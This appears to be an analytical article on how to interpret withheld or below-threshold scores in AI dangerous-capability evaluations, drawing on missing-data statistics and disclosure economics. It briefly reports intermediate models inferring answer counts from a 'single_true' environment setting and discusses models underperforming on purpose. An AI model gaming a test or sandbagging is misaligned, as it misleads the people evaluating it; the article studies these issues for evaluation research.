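| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Astra's zero is stronger evidence than Sol's that Elite challenges are harder than Hard ones. If they were no harder, Astra would have had only a 3% chance of failing all seven, so they probably are harder for Astra. Sol would have had a 27% chance, so its zero is weak evidence of any difference.

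The results in the table are also a reason not to extrapolate from the easier categories to Elite. Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on all three easier categories. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty before the run, according to its *FrontierCyber*. Those estimates evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for these models, at least between Medium and Hard, so a curve fitted to the difficulty labels wouldn't give a reliable success rate for Elite.

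### Partial credit

A test can also detect weaker abilities by giving partial credit for tasks the model doesn't finish. ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser engine, checks for 16 steps toward a working attack. The first is reaching the faulty code, later ones include causing a crash and reading protected memory, and the last is running code of the attacker's choice. The score for each flaw is the share of the 16 steps that the model demonstrates across five attempts, or 100% if any attempt reaches the last step.

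ExploitGym has many more challenges (869) but gives credit only for a complete attack. A model that always reached exactly three of ExploitBench's 16 steps would score 19% on ExploitBench and zero on a test scored like ExploitGym. If its successor reached ten steps, the ExploitBench score would rise to 63%, but the all-or-nothing score would stay at zero and would not show that the models were getting closer to a complete attack.

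The stricter test has the advantage of requiring an AI judge to confirm that the attack used the intended flaw. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different old flaw and used that. This demonstrates a dangerous skill, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of the ability to attack unfamiliar code.

Partial credit can also make a model look closer to success than it is. ExploitBench gives each of the 16 steps equal weight, although the last ones may be much harder than the first. On Anthropic's Firefox test, partial scores alone would have hidden how far Claude Opus 5 fell short of Claude Mythos 5 in completed attacks.

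### Testing each stage separately

A tester can divide a long task into stages and start the model at the beginning of each one, with the earlier stages already done. That way, the tester can see how the model does at later stages even if it fails the first. Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 to test whether an AI agent could spread on its own. On one four-stage task, two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided attempts at every stage.

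In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) used those 40 failures to calculate the maximum number of attempts a model can make while its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. Each try at one stage counts as an attempt. The maximum is 185 if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps the stages it has passed.

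The 40 failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 9% at every stage. At that rate, a model that has to pass all four stages in a row has a 0.006% chance of succeeding each time it starts. A model that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and has about a 0.8% chance of getting them within ten attempts. The same zeros can therefore be fairly reassuring for a task that allows no mistakes, such as an attack that defenders shut down at the first error, but much less so for a task that a user can save and resume.

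Both figures depend on the prepared starting points being at least as favourable as the situations the model would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work showing that stage-based estimates can understate how often a model completes the whole task. The figures also don't account for shortcuts that skip a stage or common causes that make all the attempts fail or succeed together.

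### Two low scores that misled

OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges in which a model tries to break through software that isolates programs from one another or processes untrusted files. All but one involve previously unknown flaws, so a model couldn't have memorized the answers. Sol solved one of the 22, and its successor Astra solved ten.

Sol solved none of the 14 challenges involving software that reads files, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate on such challenges was below about 20%. But its score was little help in predicting what the next model could do. Astra, the next release, solved five of the 14, so it would have been wrong to conclude from Sol's zero that the skill was years away.

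Such jumps may look more sudden than they are. On a test with 22 challenges, a model's success rate could rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the model would still have an 80% chance of solving none. Its score would probably stay at zero, then rise quickly once the success rate reached a few percent. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a skill is not improving.

Sol scored 7.6% on the protein-binding test, and the next model, Astra, scored 0.0% in both its ordinary and helpful-only versions. Only one of the five proteins in each question binds to the target, but the model isn't told that only one does.

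Someone who knew nothing about proteins, but knew there was one right answer, could score 20% by guessing. Both models did worse than that, so ignorance of biology alone can't explain their scores. They may have named several proteins, or none, when the scoring required exactly one. If so, the drop from 7.6% to zero could reflect a change in how the models answer rather than in their ability to recognise a binding protein. Refusals can also produce a zero.

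OpenAI retired the test, partly because of a flaw that could inflate scores. Some intermediate versions of its models inferred the number of correct answers from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". A model that did this and then guessed at random would have scored about 20%, well above both Sol and Astra, with no more knowledge of proteins than they had.

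## When can the reason for censoring be ignored?

The estimates so far assume only that a score reported as "below 0.60" lies somewhere below 0.60. A reader can infer more if the decision to withhold the exact score depended on how low it was. Suppose a developer publishes every score under 0.40 in full but gives only the verdict for scores between 0.40 and 0.60. A bare verdict then means that the score was between 0.40 and 0.60, but a reader who doesn't know about this practice will think it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60. Statisticians call censoring ignorable if an analyst can leave its cause out of the calculation without biasing the estimate.

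### Missing values and coarse values

The theory began with values that are missing altogether. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which likelihood and Bayesian methods can ignore the process that made them missing. First, the values must be "missing at random", meaning that, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Second, the parameters of the missing-data process must be "distinct" from the ones the analyst wants to estimate. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017), in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets*, explain that distinct parameters have no prior ties to each other.

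Scores can be "missing at random" even when the gaps follow a pattern. A developer might withhold the dangerous-capability scores of 80% of the models that do well on a public coding test and 20% of the others. If nothing else affects the decision, the scores are missing at random, and an analyst who includes the coding results can ignore the developer's rule.

Confidence limits, such as the 95% upper limits for models that fail every attempt, need a further condition, which Rubin calls "observed at random". They need it because a confidence limit describes how often a whole procedure would go wrong if someone repeated it, and that procedure includes the rule for withholding data.

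A below-threshold report gives partial information about a score. *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) extends the theory of missing data to cases where the analyst sees only a set that contains the value, such as all scores below 0.60. The set has one member when the score is known exactly and includes every possible score when it is missing.

The first condition then becomes "coarsened at random". If $A$ is the reported set, it requires

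$$P(\text{report }A\mid s)=P(\text{report }A\mid s')\quad\text{for all scores }s\text{ and }s'\text{ in }A$$

The reason for censoring can be ignored only if every score consistent with the report had the same chance of producing it. A fixed threshold meets this condition because every score below 0.60 is reported as "below 0.60". A developer who tosses a coin to decide whether to publish the exact score or only the verdict also meets it, because the chance of publishing only the verdict is one half for every score below the threshold. A developer who publishes exact scores only when they are low does not meet it, because a score of 0.50 always leads to the bare verdict and a score of 0.20 never does.

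Analysts often treat coarsening as fixed in advance when it isn't. Heitjan (1993) warns in *Ignorability and coarse data: Some biomedical examples* that this can be seriously misleading. Randomness is harmless in itself, as the coin toss shows, but it becomes a problem when the chance of a report depends on the hidden score.

### How the rule drops out of the calculation

Jaeger, in *Ignorability for categorical data*, gives a short proof that the two conditions are enough. Let $\theta$ be the model's ability and $\lambda_A$ the chance that a score in $A$ leads to report $A$. If the data are coarsened at random, $\lambda_A$ is the same for every score in the set, so it can come out of the sum:

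$$P(\text{report }A\mid\theta)=\sum_{s\in A}P(s\mid\theta)\,\lambda_A=\lambda_A\,P(s\in A\mid\theta)$$

When the analyst compares two abilities, $\lambda_A$ cancels, leaving only the probability that the score falls in the set. If the score has normal error and the threshold is $c$, this probability is $\Phi((c-\theta)/\sigma)$, the same factor that the Tobit model and g-modelling use for a hidden score.

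The cancellation also requires $\lambda_A$ to be the same for both abilities, which is why the parameters must be distinct. Suppose developers of highly capable models withhold 80% of their below-threshold scores and other developers withhold 20%. Neither group considers how low each score is, so the first condition holds. But a below-threshold score is four times as likely to be withheld if the model is highly capable, so an analyst who ignores the withholding rule misses evidence about the model's capability.

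Jaeger also proves that coarsening at random is equivalent to a "fair evidence" condition:

$$P(s\mid\text{report }A)=P(s\mid s\in A)$$

The Bayesian calculation for a below-threshold report assumed that the reason for censoring could be ignored when it cut the prior off at the threshold and scaled up the rest. With a threshold of 0.60, an analyst who began by treating all scores as equally likely estimated 0.30. If the developer publishes every score under 0.40, however, a report that gives only the verdict means the score is between 0.40 and 0.60, so the correct estimate is 0.50. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, trace the question of when such updating is valid to early work on missing and selectively reported data.

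### Why do biostatisticians say "missing not at random"?

Biostatisticians routinely call values below a detection limit missing not at random, which seems to contradict the claim that a fixed limit is harmless. Giskeødegård and Lydersen (2022), in *Measurements below the detection limit*, use the term because a value is missing precisely when it is low. Barbehenn and Zhao call this kind of missingness non-ignorable. But *Handling Missingness and Censoring in Dirichlet Mixture Models* (2026) treats censoring at a fixed threshold as coarsening at random, to which the standard ignorability conditions apply.

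Both are right, because they describe different data. If the laboratory or developer leaves a blank, the reported set contains every possible score. A score of 0.30 always produces a blank and a score of 0.80 never does, so the scores in the set don't all have the same chance of producing one. If the entry is "below 0.60", the set contains only scores below 0.60, and they all have the same chance of producing that entry.

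Ignoring the cause of the blanks also leads to a different calculation from ignoring the cause of the "below" entries. In the ten-model example, ignoring the six blanks means averaging the four published scores, which gives 0.72. The true average for all ten models must be under 0.65, because the other six scores are below 0.60. Entering "below 0.60" six times keeps those models in the likelihood, and the analyst doesn't need to know anything else about why their scores are hidden. Barbehenn and Zhao do the same with their biomarkers, even though they call the missingness non-ignorable.

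Knowing the range also helps when the values are categories. *Analyzing Coarsened and Missing Data by Imputation Methods* (van der Burg, Böhringer and colleagues, 2025) studied records of whether endometrial cancer had spread into blood and lymph vessels. Some trials graded the spread as absent, focal or substantial, while another recorded only "absent" or "present". In simulations, methods that replaced "present" with either "focal" or "substantial" had consistently less bias than methods that ignored that information or used it more crudely.

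Readers who know a developer's rule for publishing scores can infer a range for a missing score. For example, if a developer always publishes scores of 0.60 or higher, and readers know that it ran the test, an unpublished score must be below 0.60.

### Conditions for a below-threshold report

*Model-Based Co-Clustering for Censored Data* (2026) states the usual assumption for measurements, which is that the reporting rule predates the data, is known to the analyst, and doesn't depend on the quantities being estimated. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, this assumption amounts to four conditions.

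1. The developer fixes the threshold before it sees the score. If it instead set the threshold 0.05 above whatever the model scored, "below 0.60" would mean a score of exactly 0.55.
2. The developer chooses which tests to run and report without regard to their results.
3. Testers put equal effort into elicitation, whether or not the model looks dangerous.
4. The verdict follows from the score by a rule that readers know.

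A developer may still use public information in these decisions. For example, it could raise a threshold because an earlier model's published score was high, as long as the analyst includes that score in the analysis.

Three practices described earlier put these conditions in doubt. Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold after a model reaches it. Anthropic skipped some tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 because of earlier models' results. It also judged the model to be below CB-2 although the model had passed the marks on both automated tests. All three may be sensible safety policy, but an analyst can't treat the resulting verdicts like readings from an instrument with a fixed limit.

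Elicitation matters earlier, when the evaluation turns the model's ability into a score. Suppose the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, and weak elicitation lowers a model's score by 0.1 on average. A model with an ability of 0.7 will then score below 0.60 half the time, instead of 16% of the time. An analyst could correct for this if every model lost the same known amount, but not if the loss varies with ability in an unknown way. A model that underperforms on purpose creates the same problem, even if its developer meets the other three conditions.

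### Reporting the lowest of three results

An example shows how much a breach can matter. Suppose a model's ability is either 0.5 or 0.7, the measurement error is again 0.1, and the threshold is 0.60. A developer tests the model once and reports that it scored below the threshold. The model would score below the threshold 84.1% of the time if its ability were 0.5 and 15.9% of the time if it were 0.7, so the report is 5.3 times as likely if the ability is 0.5.

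Suppose the developer tries three elicitation protocols, equally good on average and with independent errors, and reports only the lowest score. The verdict is "below" unless all three scores reach 0.60. If each score has probability $p$ of falling below the threshold, the probability of a "below" verdict is $1-(1-p)^3$.

| What the developer reports | Chance of "below" if ability is 0.5 | Chance of "below" if ability is 0.7 | Ratio in favour of 0.5 |
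|---|---|---|---|
| The only result | 84.1% | 15.9% | 5.3 |
| The lowest of three | 99.6% | 40.4% | 2.5 |
| The lowest of ten | 100.0% | 82.2% | 1.2 |
| The highest of three | 59.6% | 0.4% | 149 |

A reader who knows that the developer reported the lowest of three results can calculate the correct ratio of 2.5, but one who doesn't will still calculate 5.3. If the two abilities were equally likely beforehand, the second reader will give the higher one a 16% chance instead of the correct 29%. If the developer reports the lowest of ten results, a verdict of "below" is almost no evidence of the lower ability. Reporting the highest of three makes the verdict stronger evidence, because it then means that all three attempts fell short. If the protocols share some of their errors, the ratios will be closer to 5.3.

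Publishing the selected score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the lowest of three scores is 0.55. If it were the only result, it would favour an ability of 0.5 over 0.7 by 2.7 to 1. But the other two scores must both have been higher, which would happen 10% of the time with an ability of 0.5 and 87% of the time with an ability of 0.7. Taking this into account, the result favours 0.7 by 3.4 to 1.

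Publishing all three results solves the selection problem. Senn (2008) discusses the statistician Philip Dawid's argument that selection doesn't affect a Bayesian analysis that already uses all the data. If readers learn that one result was below the threshold and two were above, the evidence favours 0.7 by 5.3 to 1, whichever result the developer puts in its headline. The argument doesn't apply to readers who never learn about the other two runs.

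### Why the data can't reveal the selection

A large collection of reports wouldn't necessarily expose a developer that always picks the lowest result. Suppose 84 of 100 equally capable models are reported as below 0.60. These verdicts fit an ability of 0.50 if each report comes from a single run, but they fit an ability of 0.61 equally well if each report gives the lowest of three runs. The models could be well short of the threshold or slightly above it, and more verdicts of the same kind wouldn't settle which, because about 84% would be "below" in either case.

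*A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) proves a general result of this kind for survival data. Researchers observe only when an animal dies and which of several possible causes killed it, but they want to know how long animals would live if only one of those causes existed. Infinitely many relationships between the causes fit the same observations. These always include one in which the causes are independent, so a good fit doesn't confirm independence.

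The resulting error can be large. In one of Tsiatis's examples, animals that withstand one cause of death tend to be more vulnerable to the other. If only the first cause existed, 37% would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary time units). The usual calculation assumes that the causes are independent and gives 14%, even with unlimited data.

An AI evaluation has the same structure if a tester gives a model harder and harder tasks until it fails or the developer ends the test. If developers tend to end tests when a model is doing alarmingly well, the models they stop testing are more capable than others that reached the same level. The record includes how far each model got and why its test ended, but not how much further it would have gone. Even the Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes that the decision to stop is unrelated to how much further the model would have gone.

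Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved a similar result for missing data. Let $y^o$ be the published scores, $y^m$ the missing ones, and $r$ the pattern of which scores are missing. Any statistical model of all three splits into

$$f(y^o,y^m,r)=f(y^o\mid r)\;f(r)\;f(y^m\mid y^o,r)$$

The observed data constrain only the first two factors. An analyst can therefore take a model in which developers withhold unusually high scores and, leaving those two factors unchanged, replace the third with one that assumes the scores are missing at random. The new model fits the published data exactly as well as the old one but predicts different values for the missing scores. For example, the hypothesis that withheld scores are 20 points higher than BenchPress would predict fits the published scores just as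 well as the hypothesis that withheld scores are ordinary.

Data can sometimes contradict coarsening at random if the analyst makes further assumptions that restrict the model. Jaeger shows that no data can contradict it when a value can fall into only finitely many categories and the analyst allows any distribution over them. In one of Jaeger's examples, the analyst assumes that two yes-or-no variables are independent, and a large enough sample would reject one version of the condition. The analyst then has to decide whether to give up coarsening at random or independence. Molenberghs and colleagues make the same point about tests for values missing not at random, which are valid only within a chosen family of models that the data can't fully verify.

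Cator (2004), in *On the testability of the CAR assumption*, found another exception in "current status" data, where researchers check each subject once and learn only whether an event has already happened. Verdicts from developers that use different thresholds on the same test have this form, and they allow a simple check. If the thresholds are unrelated to the models' abilities, the share of models below the threshold should not fall as the threshold rises. Suppose 70% of the models with a threshold of 0.40 are below it, but only 40% of those with a threshold of 0.60 are. In a large sample, this would suggest that developers of stronger models choose higher thresholds. Passing the check would prove little, because developers would also pass if they all reported the lowest of three results, whatever their threshold.

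To check whether the four conditions hold, an analyst needs information beyond the verdicts, such as a threshold published before the test, a complete log of the runs, or some of the hidden scores.

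## How do a developer's choices change what the result means?

Before outsiders see a result, the developer has chosen which tests to run, how much effort to put into elicitation, when to stop, where to set the score threshold, which old tests to drop and whether to publish the score. Most of these choices have ordinary reasons, such as a release date, a test that has become too easy or a wish not to help attackers. But a choice made for a good reason can still bias the estimate. If a developer drops a test because models now score too high on it, a reader who sees only the remaining tests will underestimate the next model. A choice is harmless to the estimate only if it doesn't depend on the score, or if it depends only on results that readers can also see.

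### Choosing the tests

A developer can change a result by choosing a different version of the same test. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a version with one correct answer per question, the same as the earlier o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this with a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hit its ceiling, so an analyst who relied on it would have missed the improvement.

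OpenAI had an ordinary reason for not using the harder version in its o3 report, because SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use it. OpenAI has since switched to the harder version, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on it, against a score threshold of 31%.

A developer can also run many tests and report only some of them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, uses a sales example to work out how a reader should respond. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product, but the buyer has time for only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one shown.

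A developer that wants its model to look safe benefits from reporting low scores. Suppose it runs ten tests and publishes only the three lowest scores, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, which average 0.20. The other seven scores must be at least 0.30, so the average of all ten is at least 0.27. If those seven are spread evenly between 0.30 and 1, the overall average is about 0.52. Readers can make this correction only if they know there were ten tests. Milgrom assumes that the buyer knows how much data the salesman has, but outsiders rarely know how many tests a developer ran.

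### Elicitation and the number of attempts

A developer's choice of elicitation method can change a score more than switching to a new model does. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples from company tests.

| Test | First score | Score with a different method |
|---|---|---|
| One set of Meta's cybersecurity tests | 5% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research | about 0.15 | about 0.72 |
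| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so they don't show the typical effect. Anthropic also warned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable to METR's. In Meta's case, the model did lack dangerous cyber capabilities, but the original 5% result wasn't evidence of that.

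Google DeepMind's score rose because the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. A model that solves a task in 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it thought developers could probably improve a model that passes 10% of the time until it passed much more often.

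Elicitation also distorts comparisons between models if the developer's effort depends on the results. For example, a developer might search for mistakes in a test run only when the score is surprisingly high, and so correct errors that raise scores but leave errors that lower them.

### Stopping early

Suppose a model can solve 70% of tasks of a certain kind, the score threshold is 60%, and the developer plans to run 50 tasks. The model has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold by bad luck. If the developer instead checks the score after every ten tasks and stops as soon as it is below 60%, the chance of a below-threshold result rises to about 23%.

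If the developer reports that the model solved five of ten tasks, readers can still make a correct Bayesian estimate, because no results are hidden, and they will treat the result as weak evidence. But readers who learn only that the model scored below 60% may assume that the developer ran the full test.

Developers more often stop because they run out of time. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that teams often work under intense time pressure before a release. A fixed deadline may leave too little time for good elicitation, but it doesn't make a "below" verdict misleading in the way selective stopping does.

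### Moving thresholds and retiring tests

Suppose a developer chooses between score thresholds of 0.55 and 0.65 after seeing the model's score. If it reports "below 0.55" whenever that is true, a report of "below 0.65" means the score was between 0.55 and 0.65. A reader who estimates the score as half the threshold will get 0.33, which is too low.

A threshold can also become uninformative even if the developer never changes it. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it considered its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, to be saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the test to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic left this warning out of its Claude 4 report and just listed the models as below the threshold.

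OpenAI's September 2026 changes to its biology tests are better documented. It retired two of its three tests for the Critical level and added three new ones. OpenAI says it was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, and the reasons it gives for the changes are unrelated to Astra's scores. One retired test checked DNA designs against another AI model's predictions, so a model could improve its score by copying the other model's mistakes. The other retired test, the protein-binding test, had a flaw that could inflate scores.

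The results also don't suggest that OpenAI changed the tests to make Astra look safer. Astra scored at most 13% of the threshold on the two retired tests. On the two new tests where higher scores are better, it reached 60% and 67% of the threshold, so the change made it look closer to Critical.

The new thresholds are a weaker point, because OpenAI calls them preliminary, expects to change them and doesn't say whether it chose them before seeing Astra's scores. If it chose them afterwards, the "below" verdicts on these tests mean little. The published scores would still be just as informative, because they don't depend on the thresholds.

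Retiring saturated tests is reasonable, but it can bias the evidence. Astra passed the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for the High level, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three because they may be saturated. If it does, Astra will be above the threshold on one of the two remaining tests. Saturated tests are the ones with high scores, so models tend to look weaker on the others. An analyst can avoid this bias by keeping the old scores in the data. OpenAI made that easier for the two retired Critical tests by publishing Astra's scores on them one last time.

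### How should a sceptical reader interpret silence?

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s: what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds information about a product. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller who knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about it. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer will conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven.

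Suppose developers want to look safe, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to a threshold of 0.60, and all of them report only "below 0.60". Readers will estimate 0.30, so every developer with a lower score has a reason to publish it. Once they do, the remaining scores average 0.45, so developers with scores under 0.45 will publish too. The average rises to 0.525, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer just under 0.60 has nothing to gain from publishing. A sceptical reader should therefore take a bare "below 0.60" to mean a score just under 0.60.

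If unravelling worked perfectly, a law against false statements would be enough, without a requirement that developers publish their scores. But unravelling requires that readers know the developer has a score, that publishing costs nothing, that outsiders can check the score, and that the developer wants readers' estimate of the model's capability to be as low as possible.

### What if some developers have no number?

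In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. In one model that grew out of this work, some managers have no information to disclose and can't prove it. In his Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith explains that this stops the unravelling because investors can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have any.

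An AI developer might have no exact score because it based its verdict on expert judgment or because a test run failed. Let $p$ be the chance that a developer has no exact score, and suppose that scores, measured as a share of the threshold, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let $t$ be the reader's estimate of the score when a developer publishes none. A developer will publish a score below $t$ and withhold one above $t$.

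The silent developers are then a mixture. Those without a number make up a share $p$ of all developers, and their models would score 0.5 on average. Those hiding a score make up a share $(1-p)(1-t)$, and their scores average $(1+t)/2$. The reader's estimate has to match the average of the mixture:

$$t=\frac{p\cdot\frac{1}{2}+(1-p)(1-t)\cdot\frac{1+t}{2}}{p+(1-p)(1-t)}$$

The solution is $t=1/(1+\sqrt{p})$, where $p$ is the share of developers with no number and $t$ is the fraction of the threshold above which developers withhold their scores. If half the developers have no number, $t$ is about 0.59, and readers who see no score should also estimate 0.59 of the threshold. For a threshold of 0.60, that estimate is 0.35, compared with 0.30 if readers simply substituted half the threshold.

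| Chance that a developer has no number | Share of developers that stay silent | Estimate for a silent developer, as a share of the threshold | Estimate if the threshold is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 71% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.51 | 0.31 |

An outsider usually won't know $p$ but can count the share of developers that stay silent, which in this example is $s = \sqrt{p}$. The estimate for a missing score, as a fraction of the threshold, is therefore $1/(1+s)$. If half of all below-threshold reports come without a score, the estimate for each missing score is two-thirds of the threshold.

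These averages are weak evidence about any one developer. When half the developers have no number to publish, those that don't publish one are only slightly more likely than average to have a model just below the threshold. Of these developers, 14% have models in the top tenth of the range below the threshold, compared with 10% of all developers.

Publishing can also have downsides for a developer, and Smith describes a second model, by Verrecchia, for that case. Suppose every developer has a score and dislikes publishing as much as it would dislike readers raising their estimate by 0.2 of the threshold. Developers with scores below 0.6 of the threshold will publish, and the rest will stay silent. Readers should then estimate 0.8 of the threshold for a silent developer. If developers dislike publishing more than they would dislike a rise of 0.5, nobody publishes, and the best estimate is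 back to half the threshold.

### Do AI developers behave this way?

OpenAI's disclosures don't match the example with $p$ at one half. For the three Critical biology tests where higher scores are better, OpenAI published scores of 60%, 67% and 88% of the threshold. All three are above 0.59, so a developer that followed the model would have hidden them. Company managers also disclose bad news more often than these models predict, according to Smith. They may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they hide it.

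$p$ also depends on the kind of verdict. A developer that has run an automated test nearly always has a score, so $p$ should be close to zero, and a drawback of publishing, such as the risk of helping attackers, better explains silence. That drawback may grow with the score, whereas Verrecchia's model assumes a fixed disclosure cost. For verdicts based on expert judgment, such as Anthropic's on CB-2, $p$ could be high. A developer can also raise $p$ by not running a test, whereas in Dye's model chance determines who has information.

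The models also assume that a developer always wants to look less capable, but it may want to look safe to regulators and capable to customers. A developer that wanted to look capable would have a reason to hide low scores, so an unpublished score could be below half the threshold. Smith mentions a related model in which publishing good news prompts another party to harm the firm, and in some versions the firm discloses only moderate results. OpenAI published Astra's score on its test of debugging AI research but not the threshold.

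Scores are also hard to verify. A buyer can count Grossman's apples, but an outsider usually can't rerun a private test on the version of the model that the developer used. Even a truthful score may be low only because the elicitation was weak. So if unravelling worked perfectly and every developer disclosed its scores, outsiders still wouldn't know what the models can do.

Readers may not be sceptical enough either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which one player chose whether to disclose a piece of information to another. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many of their partners were too trusting when they received nothing. Repeated feedback about the hidden information made them less trusting, but readers of system cards rarely get such feedback.

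For these reasons, 0.59 shouldn't replace half the threshold as the estimate for every missing score. More generally, if developers hide scores to look safe, and scores are spread evenly below the threshold, the estimate should be between half the threshold and the threshold.

### What reviewers found in company reports

In 2025, Stein-Perlman complained mainly that companies published results without explaining why those results showed that a model was safe. The specific complaints differed by company.

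| Company | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 matched or beat experts on three of four tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it was still below High | One model solved 70% of professional-level challenges, but OpenAI gave no score that would indicate danger |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro's report gave six multiple-choice results with no human scores for comparison | Scores were low, but the company gave no thresholds |
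| Anthropic | The report on Claude Sonnet 4 gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain them | The report described Claude Opus 4's results on one key set of tests only as "generally higher" than an earlier model's |

In most of these cases, a score was public but the cutoff for changing the verdict wasn't. An analyst doesn't have to estimate the score, but without the cutoff can't use it to work out what "below threshold" means in the company's other reports.

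Reed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion more systematically by checking the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM's criteria, with two people scoring most tests independently. None of the three reports fully described the elicitation or stated what results would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues also added the missing human scores to Google DeepMind's six results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the human scores on one test came from a harder version. These three reports were among the most detailed at the time, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

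Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any disagreements before finalising them. None of the three companies officially replied in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't involve the long-term memory and continual learning that real work requires, so high scores don't show that a model is dangerous. That could justify a high threshold, but Anthropic would still need to explain its choice.

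Some of this has since changed. OpenAI's report on Astra gives a score threshold for every biology test and usually explains where it came from. OpenAI also reports scores with refusals counted as successes, and used a version of the model without the usual refusals for most of the Critical tests. But the report still gives no thresholds for AI self-improvement.

The "below" verdicts also now concern a higher threshold. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post from August 2025, describes companies starting to base their safety claims on safeguards rather than on a lack of dangerous capabilities. For a model that a company already treats as High, the "below" verdict concerns Critical, where tests are newer and thresholds less certain. Claims about safeguards can be just as hard to check. According to the post, xAI said it had filters against chemical and biological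 weapons requests but did not say what they were or how well they worked.

### Would reporting rules bring the numbers back?

STREAM would do a lot to restore the missing numbers, because its checklist covers most of the choices that bias an estimate.

| Developer's choice | What STREAM asks the developer to report |
|---|---|
| Version of the test | Number and type of questions, scoring method and changes from the standard version |
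| Elicitation | Techniques used, safeguards active during the test and exact model version |
| When to stop | Number of runs and a measure of uncertainty |
| Score threshold | Results that would rule the capability in or out, and whether the developer registered in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong |
| Publishing the score | Average, maximum or similar statistics |

If a developer followed all of this, readers would have the score and could judge the threshold for themselves. But the checklist has no item for tests the developer ran but didn't report, so it wouldn't expose the selection in Milgrom's example. Its first version also covers only chemical and biology benchmarks, and excludes expert red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people, which matter most for verdicts like Anthropic's on CB-2. And as McCaslin and colleagues point out, the standard addresses the quality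 of the reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could fully report a badly elicited score.

STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details if they share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party. The statement could confirm that a score exists even if the public never sees it. In Dye's model, this would lower $p$, and readers could no longer mistake a developer that withholds its score for one that has none.

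Regulators may receive more detail than the public. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's framework might look like under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, a law on AI transparency. The company in the example commits to state-of-the-art elicitation and to lighter tests at set points, including every time effective training compute doubles. This schedule makes it harder for the company to time tests based on earlier results. The company also gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model but publishes only a summary, and in one version of the document it does so only "as necessary". The company could still limit that summary to the fact that the model was below the threshold. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either set of rules.

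Laws can also leave much of the detail to the companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, note that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into their reporting requirements. If a company's framework doesn't commit it to publishing scores, a law that only requires the company to follow its framework won't make it publish them.

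Another option is to let someone else decide what to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how outside evaluators hosted by a developer could disclose their findings. If they announced only that a review took place, readers would learn nothing about the result. A standard rating scale would help readers compare developers, and a scale with several grades would work like several detection limits. For fuller disclosure, the evaluators would publish a report after giving the developer a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, but they would keep editorial control. The developer could then not withhold a score simply because it was high.

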